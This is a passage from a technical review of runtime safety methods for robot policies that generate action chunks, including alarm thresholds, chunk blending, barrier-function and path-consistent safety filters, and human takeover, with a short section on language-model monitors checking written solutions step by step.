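A counter therefore suits a fast monitor better than one that runs once per chunk. It can also keep the conformal guarantee. An alarm occurs only if the score stays above the threshold for L checks, so the number to record from each calibration episode is the highest level at which that happened:

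$$M = \max_t\, \min(s_t, s_{t-1}, \dots, s_{t-L+1})$$

Developers can then apply the conformal formula to these values of M. The resulting threshold is never higher than the one computed from ordinary episode maxima, so it can recover some of the sensitivity lost by using the counter.

The rule for resetting the counter also affects when an alarm is raised. The formula that Pan and colleagues give for VLA-Corrector resets the count after one score below the lower threshold, but their list of settings requires five consecutive safe steps for a reset. If the settings describe the real system, five isolated spikes with a few normal scores between them could add up to an alarm, which could not happen under the formula.

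### Separate thresholds for stopping and resuming

If a robot stops at a score of 0.8 and resumes as soon as the score falls below 0.8, a score that wavers between 0.78 and 0.82 will make it stop and start repeatedly. A lower threshold for resuming, say 0.5, prevents this. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds *hysteresis*. It lengthens the pause but does not delay the stop. If the score falls by 0.1 per check at 30 Hz, getting from 0.8 to 0.5 takes an extra 100 ms.

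A system can also use a counter in each direction, as PATCH, the monitor of Zhou and colleagues, does. PATCH also blocks the release while the joints are working hard against a contact. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) calibrates separate thresholds for handing control to a person and returning it to the policy, and requires two decisions in a row for either switch. Its monitor runs at 5 Hz while the policy is in control and at 30 Hz while the person is, so the second decision delays the person's takeover by 200 ms and the policy's return by 33 ms.

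Stopping a robot unnecessarily usually wastes time, while resuming too early puts it back into the situation that caused the alarm. This is a reason to require stronger evidence for resuming than for stopping, except on robots that are dangerous to stop.

### Judging a written solution step by step

Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely in software. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of harmless tool calls would interrupt 23% of harmless five-call batches if its errors were independent.

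In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested step-by-step checking on written reasoning. Eight language models looked for errors in 237 solutions to hard physics problems, without seeing the correct answers. In one condition, a monitor read the whole solution and gave one verdict. In another, it judged each step without seeing the later ones, and a single objection flagged the solution. The risk of wrongly flagging a correct solution can therefore grow with its length. With a false-alarm rate of 16% per step, a monitor would flag 82% of correct ten-step solutions. The weakest monitor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged roughly that share of correct solutions, while the strongest, Claude Fable 5, flagged only about 3%.

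Average balanced accuracy was 0.614 when monitors checked step by step and 0.637 when they checked whole solutions. Yeadon and colleagues caution that they did not match the conditions for cost or information, since the step-by-step monitors made many more decisions and could not see how the solution ended. The small drop in accuracy also seems to come mainly from missed errors, which rose from 38.3% with whole solutions to 42.2% step by step. The averages imply that monitors passed about 65% of error-free solutions in both conditions. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged even more error-free solutions, 92%, when it read each one as a whole. The monitors were apparently less likely to flag a single step than a complete solution, which offset the accumulation of false alarms over repeated checks in this test.

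## Cancelling the rest of a chunk and joining its replacement

Truncation empties the queue of actions almost instantly, but the arm is still moving, and in the running example the replacement chunk takes 100 ms to arrive. At 50 Hz, the robot needs five more commands before then. The new chunk may also follow a different strategy from the one the arm has partly carried out.

### The first 100 milliseconds

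A robot that can safely hold its position can stop and plan from a standstill. Black and colleagues object that pauses slow the task down and make the robot move differently from the demonstrations it learned from. Both problems matter a great deal if the robot pauses after every chunk, but much less if it pauses only after an occasional alarm.

Otherwise the arm has to keep moving, either by running the next five actions of the old chunk or by following a prepared braking motion. Running the old actions is smooth, but it delays the truncation by 100 ms, so a hand moving at 20 cm/s would travel another 2 cm along the rejected plan.

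In both cases, the new chunk's five-action committed prefix should match what the arm does in the meantime, because the sixth action continues from there. If the policy ignores this, the arm can jump at the join. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that the jump between chunks averaged 1.9 times the normal distance between consecutive actions. In *SEAM*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured jerk, or how abruptly the motion changes from one action to the next, for π0.5 on LIBERO-10. It was 0.195 at the joins and 0.094 elsewhere. These figures come from routine replanning, and the jumps could well be larger after an alarm, since something has usually changed.

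### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues treat the join as filling in a partly finished sequence. Their method, real-time chunking (RTC), works with existing diffusion and flow-matching policies without retraining.

1. When a policy call starts, the system drops the actions that the robot has already run and lines up the rest of the old chunk with the new one.
2. It predicts the delay d, in control steps, as the longest of the last ten delays.
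3. It gives each action in the new chunk a weight for how closely it should follow the old one.
4. While the policy turns noise into the new chunk, the system repeatedly pushes it towards the old actions according to these weights.
5. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready, starting at the action for the current moment.

If Q is the number of steps since the previous call started, the weight of action j is

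$$W_j = \begin{cases} 1 & j \le d \\ c_j\,\dfrac{e^{c_j}-1}{e-1} & d < j \le H-Q \\ 0 & j > H-Q \end{cases} \qquad c_j = \frac{H-Q-j+1}{H-Q-d+1}$$

In the running example, H = 50, Q = 25 and d = 5. Actions 1 to 5, the committed prefix, have a weight of 1. Actions 6 to 25 overlap with the old chunk but can still change. Their weights fall from 0.88 for action 6 to 0.17 for action 16 and almost zero for action 25. The old chunk does not reach actions 26 to 50, so the policy plans them freely.

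For step 4, the system uses the estimate of the finished chunk, Â, that we met in the rule based on denoising variance. With Y for the old actions, it changes the velocity to

$$v' = v + \min\left(\beta,\; \frac{\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2}{\tau(1-\tau)}\right)(Y-\hat A)^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(W)\,\frac{\partial \hat A}{\partial A^{\tau}}$$

The last factor describes how a change in the noisy chunk would affect the finished one. Calculating it requires a backward pass through the network at every denoising step, which raised the model's latency from 76 to 97 ms. The cap β, which Black and colleagues set to 5, keeps the push from becoming infinite at τ = 0.

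The soft middle makes the new chunk more likely to continue the old strategy. The prefix alone sometimes had too little influence, especially when d was small, and the new chunk could still change direction sharply.

Black and colleagues tested RTC on six real tasks with a two-armed robot, in 480 trials across all methods and delays. Adding 100 or 200 ms of delay did not reduce RTC's throughput (the share of a task completed per unit of time), while the stop-and-wait baseline's fell steadily. RTC also finished tasks sooner than the baseline even after they subtracted the baseline's pauses, apparently because the robot made fewer mistakes. *VioLA* (2026) reports that, in a recording of a humanoid raising an arm, RTC reduced the largest change between consecutive control steps from 0.455 to 0.070.

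### Training the policy to continue a motion

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) avoids the backward pass by training the policy to continue from a given prefix. For each training example, the method picks a random delay d, gives the policy the first d actions of the demonstration without noise, and trains it to produce the rest. At run time, the robot supplies its committed actions as the prefix.

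In tests on real robots, the trained version took 108 ms per call, about five steps at 50 Hz, compared with 135 ms for the original RTC. The two had similar success rates and speeds at building boxes and making espresso. In simulation, the trained version did better at delays of two steps or more. However, designers have to anticipate the range of delays, and the method can't loosely hold the new chunk to the old one beyond the actions that are already fixed.

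*Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of training with a method called Soft RTC. It mixes some of the demonstrated action into the noise for the actions just after the prefix, so the policy learns to start from a rough plan for those actions. The table shows results on 12 simulated tasks that involve fast motion, with chunks of eight actions.

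| Method | Success, delays of 0 to 4 steps | Success, delays of 3 or 4 steps | Jerk, delays of 3 or 4 steps | Time per call, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch with no adjustment | 69.1% | 53.1% | 2.53 | 1.00 |
| Original RTC | 77.8% | 67.8% | 2.47 | 2.68 |
| Trained on the prefix only | 81.5% | 73.2% | 2.42 | 1.07 |
| Soft RTC, short middle | 80.9% | 72.4% | 2.41 | 1.04 |
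| Soft RTC, medium middle | 78.1% | 70.2% | 2.19 | 1.05 |

The trained versions had one more round of training than the policy in the first two rows, and some rows show selected training runs instead of averages. On a real sorting task with ten trials per method, the untrained baseline succeeded six times, the prefix-only version nine times and Soft RTC eight times. Soft RTC had the smallest jumps between chunks. Both comparisons suggest that a soft middle makes the motion smoother but does not help the robot complete the task.

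### Averaging, selecting and nudging

*Temporal ensembling* is an older approach. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), the paper that introduced ACT, describes a robot that queries its policy at every control step and averages all the predictions for the current moment:

$$a_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,a_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-mi}$$

The oldest prediction (i = 0) has the most weight. With 50-action chunks and m = 0.01, the newest prediction contributes only about 1.5% of the average. After a sudden change, it takes 29 new predictions, or more than half a second at 50 Hz, to outweigh the old ones.

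Ensembling raised ACT's success rate by 3.3 percentage points, but it works badly when the predictions follow different strategies, because their average may hit an obstacle that each prediction avoids. In Black and colleagues' real-robot tests with added delay, ensembling made the arms oscillate so strongly that their protective stop triggered.

*Bidirectional Decoding* (BID; Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) selects a chunk instead of averaging. At every step the policy samples several chunks, for example 16, and BID picks the one with the lowest total of two scores. The first is the distance from the previously chosen chunk, with less weight on later actions. The second is lower for chunks that are close to other samples from the policy and far from samples of a weaker, partly trained version of it. Liu, Hamid and colleagues added the second score because staying close to the previous chunk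 could prolong a bad plan.

BID had a 32% higher relative success rate over seven simulated tasks than taking a fresh sample at every step. That baseline can be weak, however. On one task without noise, fresh sampling succeeded 48.9% of the time and BID 54.4%, but running chunks without replanning succeeded 64.0% of the time. With moderate noise, BID did best at 45.3%, followed by fresh sampling at 38.3% and running chunks without replanning at 26.9%. BID also succeeded twice as often as the other methods when a real robot had to pick up a moving cup, with 20 trials per method. It needs a lot of computation for large policies. For π0.5, Black and colleagues measured 223 ms per call with 16 samples, 2.3 times as long as RTC.

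SEAM gently nudges the new chunk towards the unused part of the old one. After each denoising step, it changes the first M actions by

$$A_j \leftarrow A_j + 2\lambda\tau\,(\tau Y_j - A_j)$$

With the default λ of 0.1, the final step closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The formula needs no backward pass. Zhan and colleagues compared the methods on LIBERO-10, running 1,300 episodes per method.

| Method | Success | Jerk at the joins | Denoising time per chunk |
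|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 94.8% | 0.195 | 282 ms |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.7% | 0.031 | 282 ms |
| RTC | 95.1% | 0.090 | 345 ms |
| SEAM | 95.7% | 0.141 | 286 ms |

The three success rates around 95% are too close to rank. Ensembling gave by far the smoothest motion but also the most failures. It had to call the policy at every step, while the other methods called it every ten steps. SEAM assumes that the robot waits between chunks, so a robot that keeps moving would still need a committed prefix.

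### What to release after an alarm

All these methods make a new chunk resemble the old one. This helps when the old plan was good, but after an alarm it can carry part of a rejected plan into its replacement.

Zhan and colleagues show an RTC rollout in which the guidance kept the robot committed to an early grasp that had failed. This rollout is only an illustration. RTC's success rate on that task was 90.8%, close to the unguided policy's 91.5%. They found broader evidence when they varied SEAM's strength, λ. Doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the success rate from 95.7% to 89.5% without making the joins smoother.

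Liu, Zheng and colleagues found a much steeper drop in success. At delays of three or four steps, the rate fell from 73.2% with no soft middle to 48.6% when the soft middle covered two actions and 12.4% when it covered five. But the robot ran four actions of each eight-action chunk, so only four old actions were left to follow, and most of these soft regions extended past them. The drop may therefore have occurred partly because the policy followed filler values instead of the old plan.

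Standard RTC's weights cause a further problem if an alarm comes early, because they pull the new chunk towards more of the plan that the monitor has just rejected. Suppose the alarm starts a new call 10 steps after the previous one instead of the usual 25. More of the old chunk is left, so the soft middle stretches from action 6 to action 40. The weight of action 16 rises from 0.17 to 0.41, and action 26, which would normally be free, has a weight of 0.13.

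Guidance can also hide a problem from the monitor. TIDE and similar scores measure disagreement between overlapping chunks, which RTC and SEAM are designed to reduce. Excluding the committed prefix from the score is not enough, because guidance also pulls the soft middle toward the old plan. Developers could calibrate the threshold with guidance switched on, or compare the old chunk with an extra, unguided sample.

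None of these experiments changed the guidance after an alarm, so the following suggestions are reasoning and still need testing.

- **Committed prefix:** Keep it only if the robot will really run those actions. If continuing is dangerous, the robot should brake, and the policy should receive the braking commands as its prefix. A policy trained on prefixes from demonstrations may handle an emergency stop poorly, so planning again from a standstill could be safer.
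- **Soft middle:** Release it, or keep only the first one or two actions. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, guiding two actions reduced jerk at the joins by 24%, almost as much as guiding 20 (28%). Policies trained on the prefix alone suit this best, since they have no soft middle to release.
- **Stored predictions:** Clear the temporal ensemble, and drop BID's score for closeness to the previous chunk. The software that sends commands to the arm may need a reset too. *RoboPace* (2026), for example, describes a controller that averages the start of each new path with the old path until the old one ends.
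- **Limits on speed and acceleration:** Keep them. They protect the robot from a violent join without favouring either strategy.

The released chunk can become the reference for the next call, so normal guidance needs to be off for only one call. A false alarm may make the robot change strategy for no reason, and frequent ones could make it switch back and forth, which is another reason for a waiting period like VLA-Corrector's.

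Existing software may not make this easy. MoveIt Pro, a commercial robot-control platform, lets operators set how many actions after the prefix are guided by the old chunk. According to PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior*, the setting applies to a whole run, and a value of zero selects the default number instead of turning the guidance off.

### Checking the replacement before it runs

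A replacement chunk can be out of date or wrong. MoveIt Pro rejects chunks that would exceed joint limits or hit an object in its model of the scene. If a chunk is late, the robot pauses, then resumes without warning when the chunk arrives. PickNik cautions that the chunk may be based on images that are seconds old, and that people should never treat the pause as a safe time to approach.

TWS-V, from Li and Wang (2026), in *TWS-V*, checks the age and origin of a proposed action just before it runs.

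1. The system records which observation each proposal came from, what it is meant to act on, and when the observation was made.
2. Before the action runs, the system checks these records, the proposal's age and whether the current image still supports it. A missing time counts as unknown, and the action does not run.
3. If the proposal fails, the system requests a replacement from a new observation.
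4. The replacement has to pass its own checks. If it fails too, the system may try once more before giving up.

To allow for uncertain clocks, the system calculates the observation's greatest possible age by subtracting the earliest time it could have been made from the latest time the action could run.

Li and Wang replayed six robot chunks under four conditions. TWS-V allowed all six when they were fresh and correctly labelled. It blocked all 12 replays in which the chunk was too old or had been swapped with another, and withheld the six in which the action had no time to run. This shows that the record-keeping works, but the age limit was 30 s, far too long to catch a chunk half a second out of date.

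Checking the replacement separately prevented wrong clicks in a software test. Li and Wang ran 96 checkbox episodes and deliberately shifted the new click position in some of them. Accepting the new position unchecked led to 18 wrong clicks and 78 clean completions. With the second check, all 96 episodes were completed cleanly. A simpler rule that made the same checks did equally well.

The same check caused a failure in a robot simulation. Li and Wang moved a banana 9.94 cm as the robot's arm approached it and compared four policies from the same starting point.

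| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the old chunk until the next scheduled call | success at step 196 |
| Always replace the chunk | success at step 224 |
| Replace it if a time and image check fails | success at step 224 |
| TWS-V, which also checks the replacement | timeout at step 1,050 |

The last three policies received the same replacement chunk. TWS-V rejected it because the best match for the banana in the outside camera's view scored 0.519, below the threshold of 0.75. The robot then held still until time ran out. After Li and Wang added a check of the wrist camera's view, TWS-V accepted the same chunk and the robot succeeded at step 224.

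In another test, the destination bowl was moved 13.94 cm just before the robot released the banana. All four policies succeeded, and the three that replaced the chunk finished 48 steps sooner than the one that kept it. Both tests used a single simulated scene, and the simulation paused while the policy computed, so the results do not show how well chunks can be joined in motion or how often TWS-V would reject a good replacement.

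The timeout shows that a system needs a next step after it rejects a replacement. The policy that kept the old chunk recovered at its next scheduled call, whereas TWS-V left the robot waiting and did not try again. A sensible rule would be to query the policy again after a short hold and call a person if several replacements fail.

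## Changing the actions in a chunk to keep it safe

Repairing a chunk makes more sense than discarding it when the plan is mostly good but passes too close to something. After truncation, the arm in the running example has to wait 100 ms for a replacement, whereas many repairs take a few milliseconds and fit between two commands. (VLA-Corrector's steering also alters a chunk, but only while the policy is generating a new one.)

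### Safe sets and barrier functions

A *safe set* contains the states that the robot should never leave. Engineers describe it with a function B(s) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in all others. For collisions, B is usually the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a fixed clearance. Requiring only that B stay above zero would let the robot rush towards an obstacle until the last step, so a *control barrier function* also limits how quickly the robot may use up its margin:

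$$B(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,B(s_t)$$

Here κ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. If the robot starts in the safe set and meets this condition at every step, B can shrink but never becomes negative.

B is a valid barrier function only if, in every safe state, at least one action meets the condition. Distance alone can fail this test, because an arm that needs 3 cm to stop has no such action if it is 1 cm from a wall and moving towards it at full speed.

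The filter looks for the action closest to the planned one that meets the condition:

$$\min_a \lVert a - a^{\text{plan}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B(f(s,a)) \ge (1-\kappa)\,B(s)$$

where f is a model that predicts the next state. A planned action that already meets the condition goes through unchanged.

Suppose a gripper has a margin of 10 cm (its distance from an obstacle minus the clearance), and each action in the chunk moves it 3 cm closer. Without a filter, the fourth action would take it past the limit. With a filter set to κ = 0.3, the margin can shrink by at most 30% per step.

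| Action | Margin before | Planned move | Largest allowed move | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 3 cm | 3 cm | 7 cm |
| 2 | 7 cm | 3 cm | 2.1 cm | 4.9 cm |
| 3 | 4.9 cm | 3 cm | 1.47 cm | 3.43 cm |

The filter leaves the first move unchanged, then cuts the second to 2.1 cm and the third to 1.47 cm. After ten actions, the gripper would have 0.28 cm of margin left. With κ = 0.9, the filter would leave the first three moves unchanged and cut the fourth to 0.9 cm. With a larger κ, the filter therefore intervenes less often but slows the gripper more sharply. In both cases it restricts only movement towards the obstacle, so the gripper can still slide past if the plan includes sideways motion.

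### Filtering the whole chunk together

A filter that sees one action at a time cannot slow down early to make a later action smoother. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, a benchmark for robot safety, describe a filter that adjusts all H actions in a chunk together:

$$\min_{a,\,\xi}\; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\lVert a_k - a_k^{\text{plan}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\lVert a_k - a_{k-1}\rVert^2 + \rho\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\xi_k$$

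$$\text{subject to} \quad B(s_{k+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,B(s_k) - \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \ge 0$$

The first sum keeps the chunk close to the plan, and the second discourages abrupt changes between actions. The slack ξ lets an action violate the barrier condition, with a penalty set by ρ.

In the gripper example, solving for the three moves together gives 2.48, 2.26 and 1.58 cm, even with no smoothness term (λ = 0) and no slack. Shortening the first move by half a centimetre lets the later two stay closer to the plan. The total squared change from the plan falls from 3.15 to 2.84 cm², and the largest drop between consecutive moves falls from 0.9 to 0.68 cm.

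The slack ensures that the optimisation always has a solution, but it also lets the filter return an unsafe chunk if a safe one would score too poorly on the optimisation's objective. Cui and colleagues report that filtering whole chunks greatly reduces jitter, but they give no measurements. Their real-robot evidence is one demonstration in which π₀ moved a bowl to a plate. The arm knocked over a bottle when the filter was off and went around it when the filter was on.

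*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Its method applies the barrier condition to the whole chunk during generation.

1. After each denoising step, the system adds up the planned movements to predict the gripper's path.
2. If any step of the path would break the condition, the system finds the smallest correction to the chunk that fixes it. For ten actions this takes less than a millisecond.
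3. The next denoising step starts from the corrected chunk, so the policy can adapt the other actions to the correction.

They tested it with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles, against AEGIS, which filters one finished action at a time.

| | π0.5 alone | AEGIS | Whole chunk, during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 18.7% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| Task success | 50.9% | 68.1% | 81.6% |
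| Task success on long tasks | 35.8% | 43.8% | 76.8% |
| Average steps per episode | 278 | 262 | 300 |

The gain in task success is much larger than the gain in collision avoidance, which suggests that corrections to single actions often kept the robot safe but disrupted its task. However, the test cannot separate the benefit of looking at the whole chunk from that of correcting it during generation, because it changed both at once. The new method also took exact obstacle positions from the simulator. AEGIS normally estimates them from camera images, and if it did so here, some of the gap may come from errors in those estimates.

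### Moving obstacles and blocked paths

A filter that runs once per chunk uses obstacle positions from the start of the chunk. In the running example, a hand moving at 20 cm/s could travel 10 cm before the next update. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for filtering at the robot's control rate. Its system treats the chunk as a path to follow and adjusts the joint velocities at each control step, using a barrier function that it rebuilds from depth-camera data. The barrier protects the entire arm and any object it is holding. On SafeLIBERO, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%.

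*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes another filter that acts on each command just before it runs. It protects the gripper, wrist and forearm, and takes 2.2 ms or less in 99% of cases. In simulations that mostly used moving hazards, the filter reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the share of tasks completed without a collision from 29.4% to 50.4%. On a real arm, collisions fell from 11 in 16 episodes to 3 in 16.

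A system could combine the two approaches, planning corrections over the whole chunk and then checking each command against current obstacle positions.

Even a current, accurate filter can leave the robot stuck. If the obstacle is directly ahead, the gripper in the example creeps towards it while the policy keeps outputting forward actions. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the chunk to detect this. When the predicted path crosses an obstacle, the system compares a route to the left with one to the right. It then adds a preference for the better route to the optimisation, which must still satisfy the barrier condition. This preference guides the arm around the obstacle and back to its original path.

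The benefit was small. On SafeLIBERO, the share of tasks completed without a collision rose from 47.2% with AEGIS to 49.7%. The reported percentages imply 320 episodes per method, so the difference is eight episodes and could be due to chance. Results improved on one group of tasks (from 41.3% to 55.0%) and worsened on another (from 73.8% to 67.5%).

### Keeping the path and changing only the speed

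In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) object to pushing the arm off its path at all. A learned policy has mostly seen states that occur in demonstrations, and people usually record demonstrations without a safety filter. A filter that moves the arm sideways can therefore put it in a state the policy has never seen, where the policy's next chunk may be poor. Their path-consistent safety filter, PACS, keeps the planned path and changes only how fast the arm moves along it.

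1. PACS turns the actions it will run from the chunk into waypoints and computes the fastest smooth motion through them that respects the robot's limits. This takes about 5 ms.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, it considers the next small piece of that motion followed by a full stop along the same path.
3. It computes the space that the arm could occupy during this manoeuvre and the space that a person or object could reach in the same time. The first calculation allows for the arm straying slightly from its planned motion. The second allows for measurement errors and assumes limits on the person's or object's speed and acceleration.
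4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm carries out the next piece. Otherwise it follows the last stopping motion that passed the check.

The arm always has a verified way to stop, because it never starts a new piece of motion without one. If stopping takes 0.1 s and a hand can move at up to 2 m/s, the arm has to start braking when the hand is within about 20 cm of its stopping path, even if the hand is not moving.

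A strict rule against overlap would make handing over an object impossible, so a second mode allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below an injury threshold. The limit was 0.001 joules for putting a fork in a person's mouth. The policy in the real-robot tests received images and joint angles but no velocities, so that slowing down would not in itself make its inputs unfamiliar.

Römer and colleagues tested PACS on three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, running 100 rollouts of each.

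| Method | Average task success |
|---|---|
| Same motion planning, safety checks off | 70% |
| PACS, no contact while moving | 69% |
| PACS, low-energy contact allowed | 72% |
| PACS applied to one action at a time | 41–44% |
| Control barrier function | 4% |

Stopping the arm when necessary had almost no effect on the success rate. Planning through several actions together raised the rate by 28 percentage points compared with handling them one by one, which is further evidence for using the chunk as a whole. But the robot's original controller, without any safety checks, succeeded 91% of the time. Römer and colleagues attribute the lower success rate of their system with its checks off mainly to converting the policy's hand movements into joint movements.

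When a real robot arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area, PACS succeeded in 80% of 30 trials and a barrier filter in 43%. Across all the real-world tasks, average success was 80% with PACS and 79% without it. PACS never violated the safety limits, while the unfiltered policies violated them 56% of the time.

AEGIS raised π0.5's task success on SafeLIBERO, so the barrier filter's 4% in simulation does not mean that barrier filters generally ruin tasks. The difference is probably due to the type of obstacle. SafeLIBERO's obstacles stay where they are, so the arm has to go around them, whereas a person's hand usually moves away if the arm waits. PACS would wait indefinitely in front of a bottle that nobody removes, and Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work.

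### Learning what counts as unsafe

Some failures are hard to express as a distance. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, study a robot that must pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. No simple formula for B covers every way of tilting a soft bag.

Their *latent safety filter*, LatentCBF, learns the safe set from camera images. People label images as safe or failed, and a network learns a margin ℓ that is positive for safe states and negative for failures. A world model predicts how the learned features of the scene change after an action. Reinforcement learning then approximates a value V that satisfies

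$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

V is the lowest margin the robot will reach from state s if it acts as safely as possible from then on. Unlike plain distance, V accounts for stopping distance, because it is negative in any state from which failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. At run time the filter samples up to 7,600 actions and scores them in about 10 ms. Among the actions that meet the barrier condition, it picks the one closest to the policy's choice. If none meet it, a learned safety policy takes over.

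If V is trained as an ordinary classifier, its output jumps abruptly from safe to failed, giving little warning before the boundary. Nakamura and colleagues add a penalty that makes the margin change gradually. They also train V on both the task policy's own actions and cautious ones, since the filter must evaluate both.

They ran 60 trials per method from three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted without spilling |
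|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the safety policy when V is low | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the smoothness penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All the filters prevented spills, but only the complete LatentCBF also helped the robot finish its task. With that filter, the robot stalled only when it began from one particular position. Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter sometimes pushed the policy into unfamiliar states from there, as one would expect from Römer and colleagues' argument.

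### Switching between candidate chunks

*DREAM-Chunk* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with plans that may be safe but no longer fit the situation, for example because a loose joint has left the gripper 5 mm too far left. The system switches to another chunk that the policy has already produced, rather than calculating a correction.

1. The policy samples N chunks from the same observation.
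2. A small world model predicts the features of the scene after each action of every chunk.
3. At each control step, the system computes the features of the latest observation and finds the chunk whose prediction for that step is closest.
4. The robot runs that chunk's action for the current step.

If z is the observed feature vector at step τ and ẑ⁽ʲ⁾ is the prediction for chunk j, the choice is

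$$j^* = \arg\min_j \lVert z_\tau - \hat z_\tau^{(j)}\rVert$$

In the example, one of the other chunks may have been expected to put the gripper 5 mm to the left, so its next action suits the real position. Encoding, prediction and matching together take less than 10 ms.

Chen and colleagues use a simple probability model to explain when this should beat looking again sooner. Suppose each candidate has a probability p of containing a suitable action after a deviation, and the world model identifies a suitable candidate with probability r if there is one. The system then corrects a share r[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] of deviations. For small risks per step, a long run with switching has fewer uncorrected deviations than a shorter run without it if

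$$r\left[1-(1-p)^N\right] > 1 - \frac{Q_{\text{short}}}{Q_{\text{long}}}$$

If each candidate has a 10% chance of being suitable (p = 0.1) and there are 10 candidates (N = 10), at least one is suitable 65% of the time. If the world model then picks a suitable one 80% of the time (r = 0.8), the system corrects 52% of deviations, just enough for a 20-step run to match a 10-step run. More candidates cannot raise this share above 80%, because the world model would still pick the wrong one a fifth of the time.

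The inequality is only a rough guide. It counts deviations in one long run and one short run, but over a whole task, shorter runs end deviations sooner and don't make them less frequent. It also assumes that the candidates are independent, but Chen and colleagues found that on real robots they were mostly small variations on one plan.

On a low-cost arm, with 20 trials per task and method, success rose with DREAM-Chunk from 75% to 95% at moving a USB plug between ports, from 60% to 80% at catching a rolling object and from 35% to 45% at inserting a toy block. The largest gain, from 10% to 65% with five candidate chunks, came on a Franka arm that had to insert a can into a box that somebody moved. However, half of the 18 failures without DREAM-Chunk happened when the robot tried to pick up the can, before anyone moved the box. Sampling five chunks also increased inference time from 195 to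 635 ms and made the arm pause visibly. With 10 to 20 candidates on a remote computer, success was only 30 to 40%, probably because of the longer delays.

These robot tests compared DREAM-Chunk only with running the same number of actions open-loop, so they do not show whether a shorter Q would have worked as well. In simulation, DREAM-Chunk helped more when there was more random noise and when it had more candidates to choose from. It helped less when the policy had learned from demonstrations with few corrections, because DREAM-Chunk can select a recovery only if the policy produces one.

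### What the guarantees rest on

| Method | What it can guarantee | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter with a strict condition | the robot stays in the safe set | a safe start, correct obstacle geometry, an accurate motion model and an available safe action |
| PACS | the arm can always stop before a harmful contact | a safe start, correct limits on people's speed, measurement errors and the arm's tracking error |
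| LatentCBF | no formal guarantee | representative failure labels, a good world model and accurate learned values |
| DREAM-Chunk | no safety guarantee | a suitable candidate and a world model that can identify it |

Real systems often don't meet the conditions that a formal guarantee depends on. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter updates the hazard's position every 250 ms, and at the test speed of 50 mm/s the hazard moves 12.5 mm between updates. The filter also doesn't protect the elbow or upper arm. English and colleagues model only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee covers the whole arm, but only if the depth cameras never underestimate an obstacle's size.

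What a system does when no safe action exists matters as much as the filter. When none exists, Agarwal and Raghunathan's current software runs the original, unfiltered action. PACS uses its last verified stop, which is much safer as long as the arm can stop without dropping something or trapping a person.

None of these methods checks whether the robot is doing the right task. Cui and colleagues found that policies often made stable, collision-free grasps of the wrong object, especially when several objects looked alike. A barrier filter would let a chunk that does this through unchanged, PACS would carry it out at a safe speed, and DREAM-Chunk would help the grasp succeed. The filters also protect only against the hazards they represent. Agarwal and Raghunathan's system uses a vision-language model to identify one hazard. If the model identifies the wrong object, the arm will avoid that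 object but could still hit the real hazard.

A filter can also hide a bad plan by repeatedly correcting it. Developers could record the size of each correction and treat large or repeated ones as an alarm, although this still needs testing. If new chunks keep sending the robot toward the same obstacle, more corrections are unlikely to help, and the robot may need to rewind or ask a person to take over.

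## Returning to an earlier state or handing control to a person

Cancelling or repairing a chunk helps only if the policy can finish the task from the current state, and often it can't. Policies mostly learn from successful demonstrations, which contain few dropped cups or jammed drawers, so a new chunk generated after such a failure may be no better than the last.

For *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded simulated failures of one version of π0.5, returned the robot to roughly the moment each failure began, emptied the action queue and let the same policy continue from a new observation. On the three easier difficulty levels, the policy completed the task within a minute in 22.2% of attempts and within 90 seconds in 23.2%. On the two hardest levels, it succeeded in 7.6% of attempts. A person who took over in similar states succeeded in 88.8% of attempts, so most of these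 tasks could still be completed.

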